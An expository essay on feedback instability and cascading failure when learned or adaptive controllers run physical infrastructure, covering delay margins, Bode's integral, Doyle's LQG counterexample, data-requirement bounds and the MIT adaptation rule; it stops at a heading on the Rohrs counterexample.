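# Feedback Instability and Cascading Failure When Learning Systems Control Physical Infrastructure

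## Feedback loops, learning controllers and how failures spread

Control engineering aims to keep physical systems in a desired condition, such as a room at 21 °C, an aircraft in level flight or a power grid at its proper frequency. Its main tool is feedback, in which a controller measures the system, compares the measurement with a target, acts to reduce the difference, and then measures the result. Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* traces the idea from the steam engine's centrifugal governor to the thermostat, the autopilot and the electricity network. It also identifies instability as the main drawback of feedback. A poorly designed loop can oscillate or run away, as when a loudspeaker howls because the microphone is turned up too high. Cascading failure is a related problem in connected systems, where one breakdown makes the next more likely.

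For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the controller's rule by hand, but they increasingly use machine learning to derive it from data. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the National Academies expect large gains from connecting machine learning to the sensors and actuators of transport and energy systems, and they count physical harm from a wrong output among the most immediate concerns. A learned rule operates in the same kind of feedback loop as a handwritten one, so the same mathematics of feedback applies to both.

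### The parts of a loop

In a large building's cooling system, chillers make cold water, pumps push it through coils, and fans blow air over the coils into the rooms. Engineers call the physical system they are controlling the *plant*, which here includes the pipes, the air and the walls as well as the machines. A *sensor*, such as a thermometer in a duct, measures the plant. An *actuator*, such as a valve, pump or fan, can change it. The *controller* is the rule that turns sensor readings into commands, and the *set-point* is the target it is meant to reach. A *disturbance* is any outside influence on the plant, such as a hot afternoon or three hundred people entering a lecture hall.

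The two most important quantities are *gain* and *delay*. Gain is how strongly the controller reacts to an error. A valve might open by 5% for each degree of error, or by 50%. Delay is the time between a command and its effect on the sensor. Cold water, for example, can take minutes to reach the top floor.

A loop is *stable* if bounded disturbances produce bounded errors. Its *stability margin* is how much extra gain or delay it tolerates before its oscillations grow. *Model error* is the difference between the actual plant and the model or sampled data used to represent it, and can arise when valves stick or coils foul. In *SoK*, a survey of resilience in computer-controlled physical systems, Bulusu (2025) describes a drone that becomes unstable when it takes on a new payload but its firmware keeps the old gains.

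Many model errors are harmless, though. Åström and Murray simulate a cruise control on cars weighing between 1,000 and 3,000 kg, and the same controller brings all of them to the new speed in about five seconds. This tolerance is one of the main reasons to use feedback. Errors are dangerous when they reduce the stability margin, and an unmodelled delay is the easiest such error to work through by hand.

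### What a delay does

Let x(t) be the number of degrees by which the building is too warm at step t. At each step the controller applies a correction equal to k, the gain, times the latest reading it has, and that reading is d steps old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

With no delay, each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error shrinks for any k between 0 and 2. Delay narrows that range. Levin and May, and later Kuruklis, found the exact condition, which Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, restates and extends to two dimensions (the k in that title is the delay). In the notation used here the loop is stable if and only if

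0 < k < 2 cos(dπ / (2d+1))

The upper limit falls from 2 at d = 0 to 1 at d = 1, about 0.618 at d = 2 and about 0.15 at d = 10.

In this example, k is 0.8, which is below the limit for one step of delay but above the limit for two. The building has been one degree too warm for a while when the controller is switched on at step 0.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
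| d = 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.76 | −0.28 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.29 | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.26 |
| d = 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −1.40 | −1.56 | −1.08 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 2.15 | 2.12 | 1.09 |

After one step the building is nearly on target, but the controller is still using a reading one degree above target, so it cools again and overshoots. With d = 1, it applies two full-strength corrections before the reading changes, and the swings that follow shrink from −0.76 to 0.55 to −0.38. With d = 2, it applies three, and the swings grow from −1.56 to 2.15, then to −3.20 at step 13 and 4.55 at step 18. In a real building, the swings stop growing when the valve reaches its limits, and the plant then alternates between full cooling and none.

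The two rows are identical up to step 2, so an observer who stopped there could not tell which loop would settle and which would diverge.

Engineers allow for this with a *gain margin*, the factor by which the gain can rise before the loop goes unstable. Åström and Murray give 2 to 5 as reasonable values. At k = 0.8 and d = 1 the margin is only 1.25. Halving k to 0.4 raises it to 2.5, and the loop then stays stable with delays of up to three steps. But the loop also responds more slowly when there is no delay, with the error falling by 40% a step instead of 80%.

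An optimiser has no reason to accept that trade-off unless someone writes it into the objective. In a simulator without delay, k = 1 gives the fastest settling because it puts the building exactly on target in one step. On a plant with one step of delay, the same setting produces the sequence 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, which repeats indefinitely. This is *fragility*, a large loss of performance from a small change that the design did not allow for. The next section presents theorems on how general fragility is among learned controllers.

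Large gain and phase margins can also mislead, because each measures tolerance to only one kind of change. Åström and Murray construct a loop with a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70° (the extra lag it tolerates, where 360° is a full cycle). Yet the loop oscillates badly after every change of set-point, because a modest change in gain and lag together would bring it to the edge of instability.

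Software also adds delays. Bulusu describes a controller that is proven stable at its assumed sampling rate but runs on a computer where one overrunning task silently pushes the latency past what the proof allows. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the loop that is actually running.

### What the software is allowed to do

The harm a bad output does depends on what stands between the software and the physical equipment. In an advisory role, the software makes recommendations and an operator decides whether to follow them. If the operator accepts every recommendation, there is still a feedback loop, with some added delay.

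Software that chooses set-points leaves the fast control to the existing local controllers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a rule-based program called a Sequence of Operations normally runs a chiller plant, switching equipment on and off and sending set-points to the local controllers. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns its rule by trial and reward, can take over the choice of set-points and return control to the old program when none of its available actions is safe. DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane Technologies ran live experiments of this kind at two sites, and *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%. In one simulated plant in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026), however, an agent that chose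 the condenser-water temperature and the number of chillers to run learned roughly the rule that engineers already use, and beat a tuned version of that rule by only 1.3%.

The set-point role is safer mainly because the local controllers respond faster than the set-points change. In Åström and Murray's aircraft example, an inner loop controls the roll angle and an outer loop controls the sideways position by requesting roll angles. They make the inner loop ten times as fast as the outer one so that they can treat it as instantaneous when designing the outer loop, and then check that the approximation held. Software that changes set-points faster than the local controllers can follow loses this protection.

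When software controls actuators directly, for example by setting a valve's position, no local controller absorbs a bad command. The software's computing time also adds delay to the fast loop.

Controllers also differ in whether their rule changes after installation. A *learned controller* runs with a fixed rule that came from data, while an *adaptive controller* changes its own rule as it runs. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, make much the same distinction between offline learning, where data collection and learning typically happen apart from operation, and online learning, which updates the model or the rule during operation. Adaptation puts a second loop around the first, because the plant's response alters the rule and the altered rule changes the response. In the delay example, k would change from step to step, so a test would cover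 only the k in use when the test was run.

Schoellig and colleagues also compare learning methods by the guarantees they can support. Fitting a linear model with a stated error bound can make it possible to prove stability for every plant within that bound. For model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no description of the plant's dynamics, they list the closed-loop guarantees as "none intrinsic". Such a controller may still be stable, but any assurance has to come from elsewhere, for instance from testing or from a *safety filter*, a separate check that alters any command that would break a safety limit.

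### Why good prediction is not good control

A controller built on a model may not work even if the model predicts a building's temperature almost perfectly from last year's records. One reason is that feedback magnifies differences between the model and the building that are barely visible in the records.

Åström and Murray compare two plants that differ only by two small lags of 0.025 seconds each:

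P₁ = 100/(s + 1) and P₂ = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

The variable s lets engineers write differential equations as algebra, and P₁ is a plant that amplifies its input a hundredfold and takes about a second to respond. P₁ and P₂ respond almost identically to the same step command. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a software tutorial that reworks the example, adds measurement noise, which makes it very hard to tell which model fits the data better. When a controller feeds back the whole error, however, P₁ settles and P₂ becomes unstable. Cutting the feedback gain from 1 to 0.2 stabilizes P₂, with a gain margin above 4. P₂ was therefore controllable, but the step-response records did not show that a gain of 1 was too high.

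A third plant, P₃ = 100/(s − 1), shows the opposite mismatch. It is unstable without feedback, so its recorded response looks nothing like that of P₁, but under the same feedback the two behave almost identically. The Vinnicombe metric, or ν-gap, measures how far apart two plants are when they operate inside a loop, on a scale from 0 to 1. JuliaControl computes a ν-gap of 0.89 between P₁ and P₂, and 0.02 between P₁ and P₃. Ordinary curve-fitting minimises prediction error without taking the ν-gap into account.

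The other reason is that the controller's actions change the data it later receives. Last year's records show how the building behaved under last year's controller. If that controller opened the valve whenever rooms were warm, open valves and warm rooms appear together in the records, and a model can use that correlation to predict accurately while the old controller is still running. A new controller based on the same correlation might shut the valve to cool the rooms. A competent engineer would catch this mistake, but subtler versions are harder to spot.

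Records also become sparse in the operating conditions an optimiser would move a plant towards. In another of the simulated plants in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, warmer chilled water improves the chiller's efficiency by roughly 3% per degree but requires more flow. Above about 8 °C, the pump reaches full speed and the plant can no longer hold its supply-air temperature. If the records stopped at 7 °C, they would include the efficiency gain but no examples of the pump at its limit, and a controller trained on them to save energy could raise the water temperature beyond the range they cover.

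*Shadow operation*, in which a controller runs on live data but its commands are logged and not carried out, only partly solves this. It can expose crashes and absurd commands. But the old controller still drives the plant, so the new controller's commands never affect the data it receives. A shadow run of the delay example at k = 0.8 and d = 2 would log small, sensible-looking corrections, because the old controller would be keeping the building near its target.

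Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the controller. The National Academies report that a learned controller beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, but that human champions easily outflew it after the track changed slightly. Such sensitivity to conditions is the reason for specifying an *operating envelope*, the range of conditions within which a system's makers claim it is safe.

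### From a fault to a cascade

Bulusu distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A *fault* is a deviation in a sensor, actuator or software signal. An *error* is the resulting deviation in the controller's estimate of the plant. A *failure* occurs when errors grow until they break a safety or mission requirement. In the cooling plant, a thermometer that reads two degrees low is a fault, and the controller's wrong estimate of the room is an error. If a server hall overheats as a result, that is a failure. The control loop can amplify errors by itself. In an attack that Bulusu cites, a single acoustic tone makes a drone's gyroscope resonate, the biased reading passes into the attitude controller, and the drone loses stability.

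A *cascade* is a sequence of failures in which each makes the next more likely. One chiller trips on a hot day, the others take up its load, and one of them exceeds its limit and trips too. Each shut-off may be right for the machine it protects. Power grids have the same problem on a continental scale. Åström and Murray list the defences, which include reducing voltage, splitting the network and disconnecting lines or customers, and note that large failures still happen occasionally. They also mention slow oscillations between distant regions after regional grids were joined. Whether a fault dies out or spreads depends heavily on how the network is connected, and researchers study this with models of cascading failure.

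Learning software could also link failures at separate sites. Copies of one learned controller at fifty sites all have the same model error, so a heatwave outside their training data could affect all fifty in the same afternoon.

The experiments with Trane were limited to two sites and included a comparison with the existing control and a fallback to the old program. *Open-ended live deployment* means putting a system into real operation with no fixed operating envelope, no acceptance test and no end to changes in its behaviour. The dispute over professional negligence is about whether someone who does this before *verification* falls below the standard of caution by which a court or a profession judges conduct. Verification means showing by proof, analysis or test that the system meets a stated requirement. The answer depends largely on how much anyone can verify before the system starts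 controlling the real plant.

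## What theory proves about the limits of learned controllers

Control theory has several theorems on the limits of what a controller can achieve and on how much data it takes to find a good one. A theorem can cover every controller of a certain kind, including ones nobody has built, while a test covers only the conditions someone thought to try. Nearly all of these theorems assume a linear plant, in which doubling the input doubles the response. Real plants are only roughly linear, and usually only near one operating point, so applying the results to a chiller or a power station takes some care.

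### Bode's integral

The *sensitivity function*, S, describes how well a feedback loop rejects disturbances. At each frequency ω, |S| is the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without. A value of 0.1 means that feedback reduces the error at that frequency by 90%, while a value of 3 means that feedback triples it.

Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, showed in the 1940s that |S| cannot be small everywhere. Suppose the plant and the controller are each stable on their own, the closed loop is stable too, and the gain around the loop falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. Then

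∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas cancel exactly. If a controller holds |S| at 0.1 from 0 to 1 rad/s (1 rad/s is about one cycle every six seconds), that band contributes −2.3 to the integral. If the offsetting amplification is spread evenly between 1 and 3 rad/s, ln|S| must be 1.15 there, and the loop amplifies disturbances in that band by a factor of about 3.2.

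In practice, the amplification tends to fall in a narrow band just above the frequencies the controller handles well. In theory, the loop could spread it across the range from 1 to 100 rad/s, where it would be only 2%. The controller would then have to shape the loop accurately up to 100 rad/s, where actuators lag and models are least accurate.

The loop is also closest to instability in that band. A peak of M in |S| guarantees a gain margin of at least M/(M − 1). For a peak of 3.2, the guaranteed margin is about 1.5, below the 2 to 5 that Åström and Murray recommend, though the actual margin may be larger.

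Plants that are unstable without feedback make the trade-off worse, because the integral then equals π times the sum of the plant's unstable growth rates instead of zero. If the plant's error would grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every second without control, the integral rises to 3.14, which requires more amplification. The same controller now amplifies disturbances between 1 and 3 rad/s by a factor of about 15, and the guaranteed gain margin drops to 7%.

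These limits apply regardless of how the controller was produced. The theorem covers linear controllers, but a smooth neural network behaves almost linearly for small disturbances around a steady state, so the same trade-off applies there. Training that scores errors only at the frequencies present in its data will tend to push the amplification to frequencies that the data lack.

### An optimum that hides an instability

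An unstable plant also restricts S in a way that may not show up in a training score at all. *Challenges in Model Agnostic Controller Learning for Unstable Systems* (Sznaier and Bozdag, 2025) studies a plant that multiplies its own error by a factor a, greater than 1, at every step. The controller must follow a brief rectangular pulse in the set-point with the smallest tracking error. The lowest error that any stabilising controller can achieve is a·r·√2, where r is the height of the pulse. A standard search routine over simple controllers found one with an error of r·√2, which is 9% lower when a = 1.1, but that controller does not stabilise the loop.

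With a = 1.1, the new controller computes each command as the previous command, plus the current error, minus 1.1 times the previous error. Starting from rest, it puts the plant on target in one step and keeps it there. If a disturbance then pushes the output off target by 1, the deviation falls to 0.1 after a single correction, then grows by 10% a step to 0.11, 0.121 and so on. After that correction, the controller's command goes to zero and stays there, because the current error minus 1.1 times the previous error is exactly zero whenever the error grows by 10% a step. By step 50 the deviation is nearly ten times the original push.

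Sznaier and Bozdag prove that any continuous controller with a finite memory, linear or not, must have this hidden instability if it reaches the r·√2 score with a bounded response to set-point changes. They also trained a small neural network that reached the score, and adding a little random noise to its commands made the output grow without limit.

Two repairs are possible, but both require some knowledge of the plant. The first is to add noise during training. On one example plant, adding noise to the commands exposes the instability but reduces performance by 25%, while adding it to the set-point does not expose the instability. On a second plant, noise on the commands left a hidden instability, which a small disturbance to the set-point then triggered. So someone who trains a controller without a model to avoid modelling the plant still has to know enough about the plant to choose where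 to add the noise. The second repair is to stabilise the plant with a simple controller first, then let the learning algorithm improve on it. This works as long as the plant has no inverse response.

### Optimal control and Doyle's counterexample

Much of reinforcement learning descends from optimal control, the study of controllers that minimize long-run cost. Its standard problem is the *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR, where the cost is a weighted sum of squared deviations from target and squared control effort. LQR assumes that the controller measures the plant's whole *state*, every quantity needed to predict what the plant will do next. The optimal rule then applies a fixed gain to each of those quantities.

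LQR has very good stability margins. MIT's lecture *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) gives a phase margin above 60° and a gain that can at least double or halve, provided the penalties are positive and contain no cross-terms between state and command. A sine wave sent around the cut loop comes back multiplied by a complex number L. When L = −1, the wave sustains itself and the loop is on the edge of instability. In an LQR loop, L stays at least a distance of 1 away from −1 at every frequency, so it can cross the negative real axis only at −2 or beyond. Raising the gain moves such a crossing further out, and the gain has to fall by at least half before the crossing reaches −1.

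Since S = 1/(1 + L), this means that |S| never exceeds 1, so an LQR loop seems to suppress disturbances without amplifying any. This doesn't contradict Bode's integral, because the loop gain falls off only as 1/ω, too slowly for the theorem to apply. Any extra lag in a real actuator or sensor steepens the fall-off and makes Bode's constraint apply again.

Few real plants have a sensor for every part of the state, and all sensors are noisy, so the state is usually estimated with a *Kalman filter*. The filter predicts the state from a model and the known commands, then corrects its prediction in proportion to the difference between the predicted and actual measurements. Applying the LQR gains to this estimate gives the *linear quadratic Gaussian* controller, or LQG. For a known linear plant with Gaussian noise, no other controller has a lower average cost. Whether LQG kept LQR's guaranteed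 margins was an open question until Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that it has no guaranteed margins.

His proof is a two-state example:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
ẋ₂ = x₂ + m·u + w
y = x₁ + v

Here u is the command, y the measurement, w a random disturbance and v the sensor noise. The true actuator gain is m, and the designer assumes that m = 1. The optimal controller applies the same gain, f = 2 + √(4 + q), to both estimated states, where q is the weight on deviations. The estimator corrects both states with the same gain, d = 2 + √(4 + σ), where σ is the assumed strength of the disturbance.

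The plant and estimator together form a system with four states. It can be stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial is positive, and two of those coefficients depend on m:

1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0
d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)·d·f > 0

With f = d = 10, the first condition fails once m passes 1.01, and the second fails once m drops below 0.92. An actuator just over 1% stronger than assumed therefore destabilises the loop. With f = d = 100, the limit is 0.01%. Gentler settings don't help much, because both gains are always above 4, so an actuator more than 6.25% too strong always destabilises the loop.

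Part of the cause is how the estimator corrects prediction errors. It predicts the effect of each command assuming m = 1, so a stronger actuator moves the plant further than predicted. The actuator acts directly only on x₂, but in the noise model disturbances affect x₁ and x₂ equally, so the estimator corrects both by the same amount. The controller then applies large gains to the resulting inaccurate estimate.

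Doyle pointed out that the margins shrink when the designer penalises effort less or assumes a stronger disturbance, two changes that control engineers had often thought would make a design less sensitive. He added that stable plants with the same problem are easy to construct.

The missing margin comes from the LQG design, not the plant. A simple controller that responds to the measurement and its rate of change, u = −(25y + 10ẏ), gives the loop the polynomial s² + (10m − 2)s + 1 + 25m, which is stable for every m above 0.2. This controller amplifies sensor noise far more than LQG does, but it stays stable over a wide range of actuator strengths. Doyle suggested designing the estimator for added fictitious noise, which sacrifices some optimality to gain margin. Ursu and Toader present LQG/LTR, a developed form of this approach, as the remedy for LQG's missing margins.

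Doyle disproved a guarantee, so engineers have to check each LQG loop, but plenty of them pass. Ben Recht (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem in *At least it's an ethos?*, a post for his graduate course at Berkeley, when he calls the LQR margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion". Doyle's result is still a concern for learned controllers, because an algorithm that minimises average cost in a simulator with the exact actuator gain converges on the LQG controller or something close to it, and its margin can shrink as its score improves.

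### How much data a fragile plant needs

Doyle's designer has the right model apart from one number, but a learning algorithm has to learn the model, or the controller itself, from data recorded from the plant. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) derive a lower bound on how much data this requires.

In their set-up, someone runs the plant N times under an exploratory controller and records the commands and measurements. An algorithm of any kind turns the records into a fixed linear controller, which then runs on the plant. Its *excess cost* is its LQG cost minus that of the best possible controller. Once N is large enough,

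excess cost ≥ Tr(H·FI⁻¹) / (4N)

The left-hand side averages over possible records for the worst plant in a small neighbourhood of the one in question. The neighbourhood is needed because an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same answer could be right for one particular plant.

H, the Hessian, measures how steeply the cost rises when the design uses slightly wrong parameters. FI, the Fisher information, measures how much information one run provides about those parameters, and the trace Tr adds up the contributions of the parameters. With a single unknown parameter, the bound is H/(4N·FI). The bound is large when the design is sensitive to a parameter about which each run provides little information. It holds for any algorithm, so a learner cannot avoid it by using a longer history of measurements, a common remedy in reinforcement learning.

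Lee and colleagues apply the bound to a discrete-time relative of Doyle's plant, again with the strength of the actuator unknown. One number, σ, sets both the effort penalty and the sensor noise. As σ shrinks, H grows as 2048·σ^(−3/2) while FI levels off, so making σ a hundred times smaller multiplies the data needed by a thousand. The cost of the ideal controller meanwhile settles to a constant, so the control problem looks no harder. Oddly, the added difficulty comes from a better sensor and a smaller effort penalty, which together encourage very aggressive control.

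The same plant shows that LQR's margins do not always carry over to sampled controllers. Even with the full state measured, the excess gain needed to destabilise the loop is less than 2√σ, or under 2% for σ = 0.0001. Postlethwaite (2000), in an email reply titled *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, notes that the margins of sampled designs approach the continuous-time ones as sampling gets faster.

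Lee and colleagues call the Doyle-like example contrived, with no immediate physical motivation, but they say similar sensitivity appears in plants that respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others. A variant that is stable without feedback has the same σ^(−3/2) growth, but with a constant about 800 times smaller.

The theorem assumes that the plant is linear with Gaussian noise, that the model has the right form, and that the controller never changes after training, so it does not cover adaptive controllers. It also requires N to exceed a threshold whose size the paper does not specify. The bound applies to cost rather than stability. A controller can have a high cost and still be stable, and the excess cost shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

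### Designing from an estimated model

An older result looks much more encouraging. It concerns *certainty equivalence*, the simplest way to use data, which is to fit a model and then design the controller as if the model were exact. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) prove in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that, for both LQR and LQG, the excess cost of this approach grows only with the square of the model error, so halving the error cuts the excess to a quarter. An earlier robust method by Dean and colleagues designs for every plant within the error bound, and its bound on excess cost grows in proportion to the error.

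This fits with the 2026 bound. Model error typically falls as 1/√N, so its square falls as 1/N, the same rate that Lee and colleagues find. They also show that certainty equivalence comes within a factor of two of their lower bound when data are plentiful. The method is called efficient because of this rate, but its fragility appears in the constant that multiplies the rate. In the LQR guarantee of Mania and colleagues, that constant includes the fifteenth power of a quantity describing the size of the plant and its optimal controller. If that quantity is 3, this factor alone exceeds 14 million. Mania and colleagues say they chose a short expression over a tighter one, so the figure reflects their proof more than it reflects real plants.

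The more important limitation is that the result holds only when the model error is already small. Mania and colleagues stress that guaranteeing that certainty equivalence stabilises the plant requires a much smaller error than robust design does. Robust design tolerates more model error at the expense of performance. At the largest error that Dean and colleagues' theorem allows, the leading term of the guarantee permits an excess of twice the optimal cost.

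So the choice depends on how much is known about the plant. With abundant data, the plain method achieves a lower control cost. With little data, robust design may be the only one of the two that guarantees stability. Lee and colleagues similarly say that below their threshold, a fixed robust controller that ignores the data can be hard to beat. Matni argues for combining the two, using data to reduce the uncertainty and feedback to cope with the rest, in *What do we know about learning and the Linear Quadratic Regulator?*, a set of slides on joint work with Dean, Mania, Tu and Recht. Robust control also has a practical drawback. Recht describes it as difficult and seldom taught, and isn't sure that Berkeley ever teaches it.

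More data cannot correct a model that has the wrong form. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the designer sets one of two actuator coefficients to a value that is off by ε and estimates only the other from data. The estimate converges to the true value, but the resulting controller still has an excess cost of about ε²·H, however many runs the designer collects. Since H grows without limit as σ shrinks, even a tiny ε can lead to a very large excess cost. A model that leaves out a delay or a valve's tendency to stick has this kind of error.

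### Plants that stay hard under any controller

A better design method solves the problem with Doyle's plant, but some plants are hard for any controller. The classic case is the *non-minimum-phase* plant. Many of these plants have an inverse response, meaning their output first moves in the wrong direction. For example, adding cold water to a boiler can make the water level fall before it rises, because the cold water collapses steam bubbles. A controller that reacts strongly to the initial drop adds more cold water and lowers the level further, so it has to respond gently. Classical theorems limit how robust any controller for such a plant can be.

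Lee and colleagues show that these plants can also be hard to learn. In their example, a number ξ sets how close the inverse response comes to cancelling the plant's slow dynamics. As ξ approaches zero, part of the plant's behavior gradually stops showing up in the sensor's readings. They also study a sensor that measures the first state plus s times the second.

| What changes | Sensitivity H | Information FI per run or step | Lower bound on excess cost |
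|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle-like plant, σ → 0 | 2048·σ^(−3/2) | levels off | ∝ σ^(−3/2)/N |
| Inverse response, ξ → 0 | at least ∝ ξ^(−7) | at most ∝ ξ^(−3) | ∝ ξ^(−4)/N |
| Sensor weight, s → ∞ | 86·s | 18.6/s² | ∝ s³/N |

The second row makes learning look harder than it is, because the optimal cost also rises steeply as ξ shrinks. Relative to that cost, the bound grows as 1/ξ, so halving ξ doubles the data needed to come within a given percentage of the optimum. In the third row, learning gets harder because the design becomes more sensitive to the unknown parameter and each run provides less information about it.

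The remedy in such cases is often a change of hardware. Moving a sensor can weaken or remove an inverse response, which training cannot do. Lee and colleagues work through a version of the third example, with different noise, in which an engineer chooses s between 0 and 3. A larger s improves control performance and makes the design less sensitive, but it also makes the unknown parameter slower to learn from the records. The best s therefore increases with the amount of data, and a sensor that is ideal for a well-understood plant may be a poor choice when the plant must still be learned. Finding the exact best s would require knowing the true value of the unknown parameter. Lee and colleagues suggest using a worst-case value instead and leave the problem to later work.

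### Gains computed directly from data

Some methods calculate feedback gains directly from the plant's records, without a model, so they depend heavily on what those records contain. Lee and colleagues show that a plant running under a nearly optimal controller can produce records with no information about a parameter that matters for control.

Suppose a plant follows x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), where x is the error and u is the control input, and the old controller always applied u = −0.5x. In the records, the error shrinks to 60% of its size at each step, so a − 0.5b = 0.6. The pair a = 1.1 and b = 1 fits, and so does a = 100.6 and b = 200. Keeping the gain at 0.5 is safe for every plant that fits the records. At a gain of 0.51, the first plant is still stable, but the second multiplies its error by −1.4 at every step, so the error grows. Any change in gain, however small, would make some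 plant that fits the records unstable. An engineer would rule out b = 200 using physical knowledge that is not in the records.

Li, Shakouri and Camlibel (2025), in *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains*, call a gain *extremely fragile* when an arbitrarily small change to it can destabilise some of the plants consistent with the data. This fragility comes from uncertainty about which of those plants is the real one. They prove that it cannot occur when the plant is known exactly, because a stabilising gain then still works after any sufficiently small change.

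For less extreme cases, Li and colleagues measure how far the gain can move, in any direction, before the loop loses stability. The gain might change because of rounding, a sensor or actuator fault, tampering with the training data, or an engineer retuning the controller years later. The exact distance is generally hard to calculate when a plant has several inputs and outputs, so they calculate a safe lower bound, using a type of optimisation that computers solve reliably. The same method finds the least fragile gain. The designer can check this bound before installation, but the method covers only linear plants and noise within a stated limit.

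*Probing* the plant, by adding small deliberate variations to the commands, solves the problem in the one-line example. A few commands other than −0.5x would make it possible to estimate a and b separately. But probing disturbs a plant that people may be relying on, and actuator limits restrict the size of the variations. Probing also has diminishing value on a badly instrumented plant. In the third row of the table, probing noise of amplitude 100 raises the information about 950-fold, yet the information still falls as 1/s². Recht reports that the robotics students he has spoken to all say that time spent identifying their system improves performance enormously. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the theorems.

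### Coupled loops and nonlinear plants

Most infrastructure has many loops that affect each other, and a margin measured on one loop at a time can be badly misleading. *Structured Uncertainties* (2026), another of Recht's course posts, gives a numerical example. If the gains of all the loops are wrong by the same proportion, the system tolerates errors up to a size of 2. If an error in one loop can leak into another, it tolerates no more than 0.004, which is 500 times less. Once the engineer has decided which patterns of error are plausible, Doyle's *structured singular value* gives the right figure for them, though it can be hard to compute.

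Recht argues that these lessons should also worry people who work with nonlinear systems. If a robustness problem shows up in simple linear cases, he writes, "we shouldn't just hope that it's not there on hard nonlinear ones." This is a judgement about where the burden of proof lies, not a theorem.

Some of the linear theory provably extends to nonlinear systems. If a smooth nonlinear loop has an unstable linear approximation at its operating point, the operating point itself is unstable, so an actuator error that destabilises the approximation will also push the real plant away from its target. The plant might then run away or settle into a bounded oscillation, and this result does not determine which. Sznaier and Bozdag's theorem also covers nonlinear controllers directly, but it assumes a linear plant. Bode's integral and the 2026 data bound have no such extension here.

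Linear intuition can also be too pessimistic. For the simplest linear plant, ẋ = u, negative feedback stabilises it and positive feedback destabilises it, and engineers commonly assume that the two cannot both stabilise a system. *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2025) shows that this rule can fail for nonlinear systems. A nonlinear plant may therefore allow control that the linear rule appears to forbid. This weakens any claim that nonlinear plants must be at least as fragile as linear ones, but an operator who wants to rely on such an exception would have to show that it applies to the plant in question.

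## What theory proves about controllers that adapt while running

The theorems in the previous section apply to controllers whose rules stay fixed while they run. In an adaptive controller, each error also changes the controller's parameters, and the new parameters affect the next error.

A linear plant under a fixed linear controller is either stable or unstable, whatever set-point the operator chooses. Adaptation makes the loop nonlinear, so the same controller can be stable at one set-point and unstable at another, or operate normally until a small disturbance destabilizes it.

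### The MIT rule

Engineers began designing adaptive controllers in the 1950s for high-performance aircraft, whose response varies too much across flight conditions for one set of gains. (An adaptive autopilot of this kind was flying the X-15 rocket plane in its fatal 1967 accident.) Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the basic method to Whitaker and colleagues in 1958. It became known as the MIT rule:

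dθ/dt = −γ · e · ∂e/∂θ

Here θ is a controller parameter and γ is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast θ changes. The error e is the plant's output minus the output of a *reference model*, a simulated plant that behaves the way the designer wants. The rule moves θ in the direction that reduces e², which is gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks.

Suppose the plant obeys y″ + y′ + y = u and the controller sends the command u = θr, where r is the set-point. The reference model is the same plant with θ = 1, so the rule should bring θ to 1. For any fixed θ, the plant settles. Once the reference model has settled at r, the MIT rule becomes dθ/dt = −γre, and the whole system is stable only if

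γr² < 1

With an adaptation gain γ of 0.5, the plant settles at a set-point of 1, where γ times the square of the set-point is 0.5. At a set-point of 1.5, that product is 1.125 and the oscillations grow. Because stability depends on this product, doubling the set-point cuts the largest safe adaptation gain to a quarter.

The system becomes unstable because the plant takes time to respond to a change in θ, and the rule keeps changing θ in the meantime. If the plant were y′ + y = u, which has less lag, the system would be stable for any γ. Annaswamy and Fradkov likewise say that the rule is prone to instability when there is enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters.

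### The proofs of the 1970s

Researchers then designed adaptation rules around a *Lyapunov function*, a single quantity that measures how far the whole system is from its goal and provably never rises. A plant with one state is enough to show the method. Let x′ = ax + u, where a is unknown and may be positive, in which case the plant runs away without control. The controller applies u = −θx and adapts by θ′ = γx². Define

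V = x² + (θ − a − 1)²/γ

The rate of change of V is −2x² for any value of a, so V never increases. Therefore x and θ stay bounded and x goes to zero, for every adaptation gain and every starting point.

The proof works because u acts on x immediately, which lets the unknown a cancel out. More general proofs need similar conditions. Annaswamy and Fradkov list four for plants with only some of their states measured. The plant's order, the sign of its gain and its *relative degree* (roughly the number of integrations between the command and the output) must be known, and the plant must have no inverse response. In the simplest version, the lag of the loop that drives the adaptation must also stay within 90° at every frequency.

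### The Rohrs counterexample

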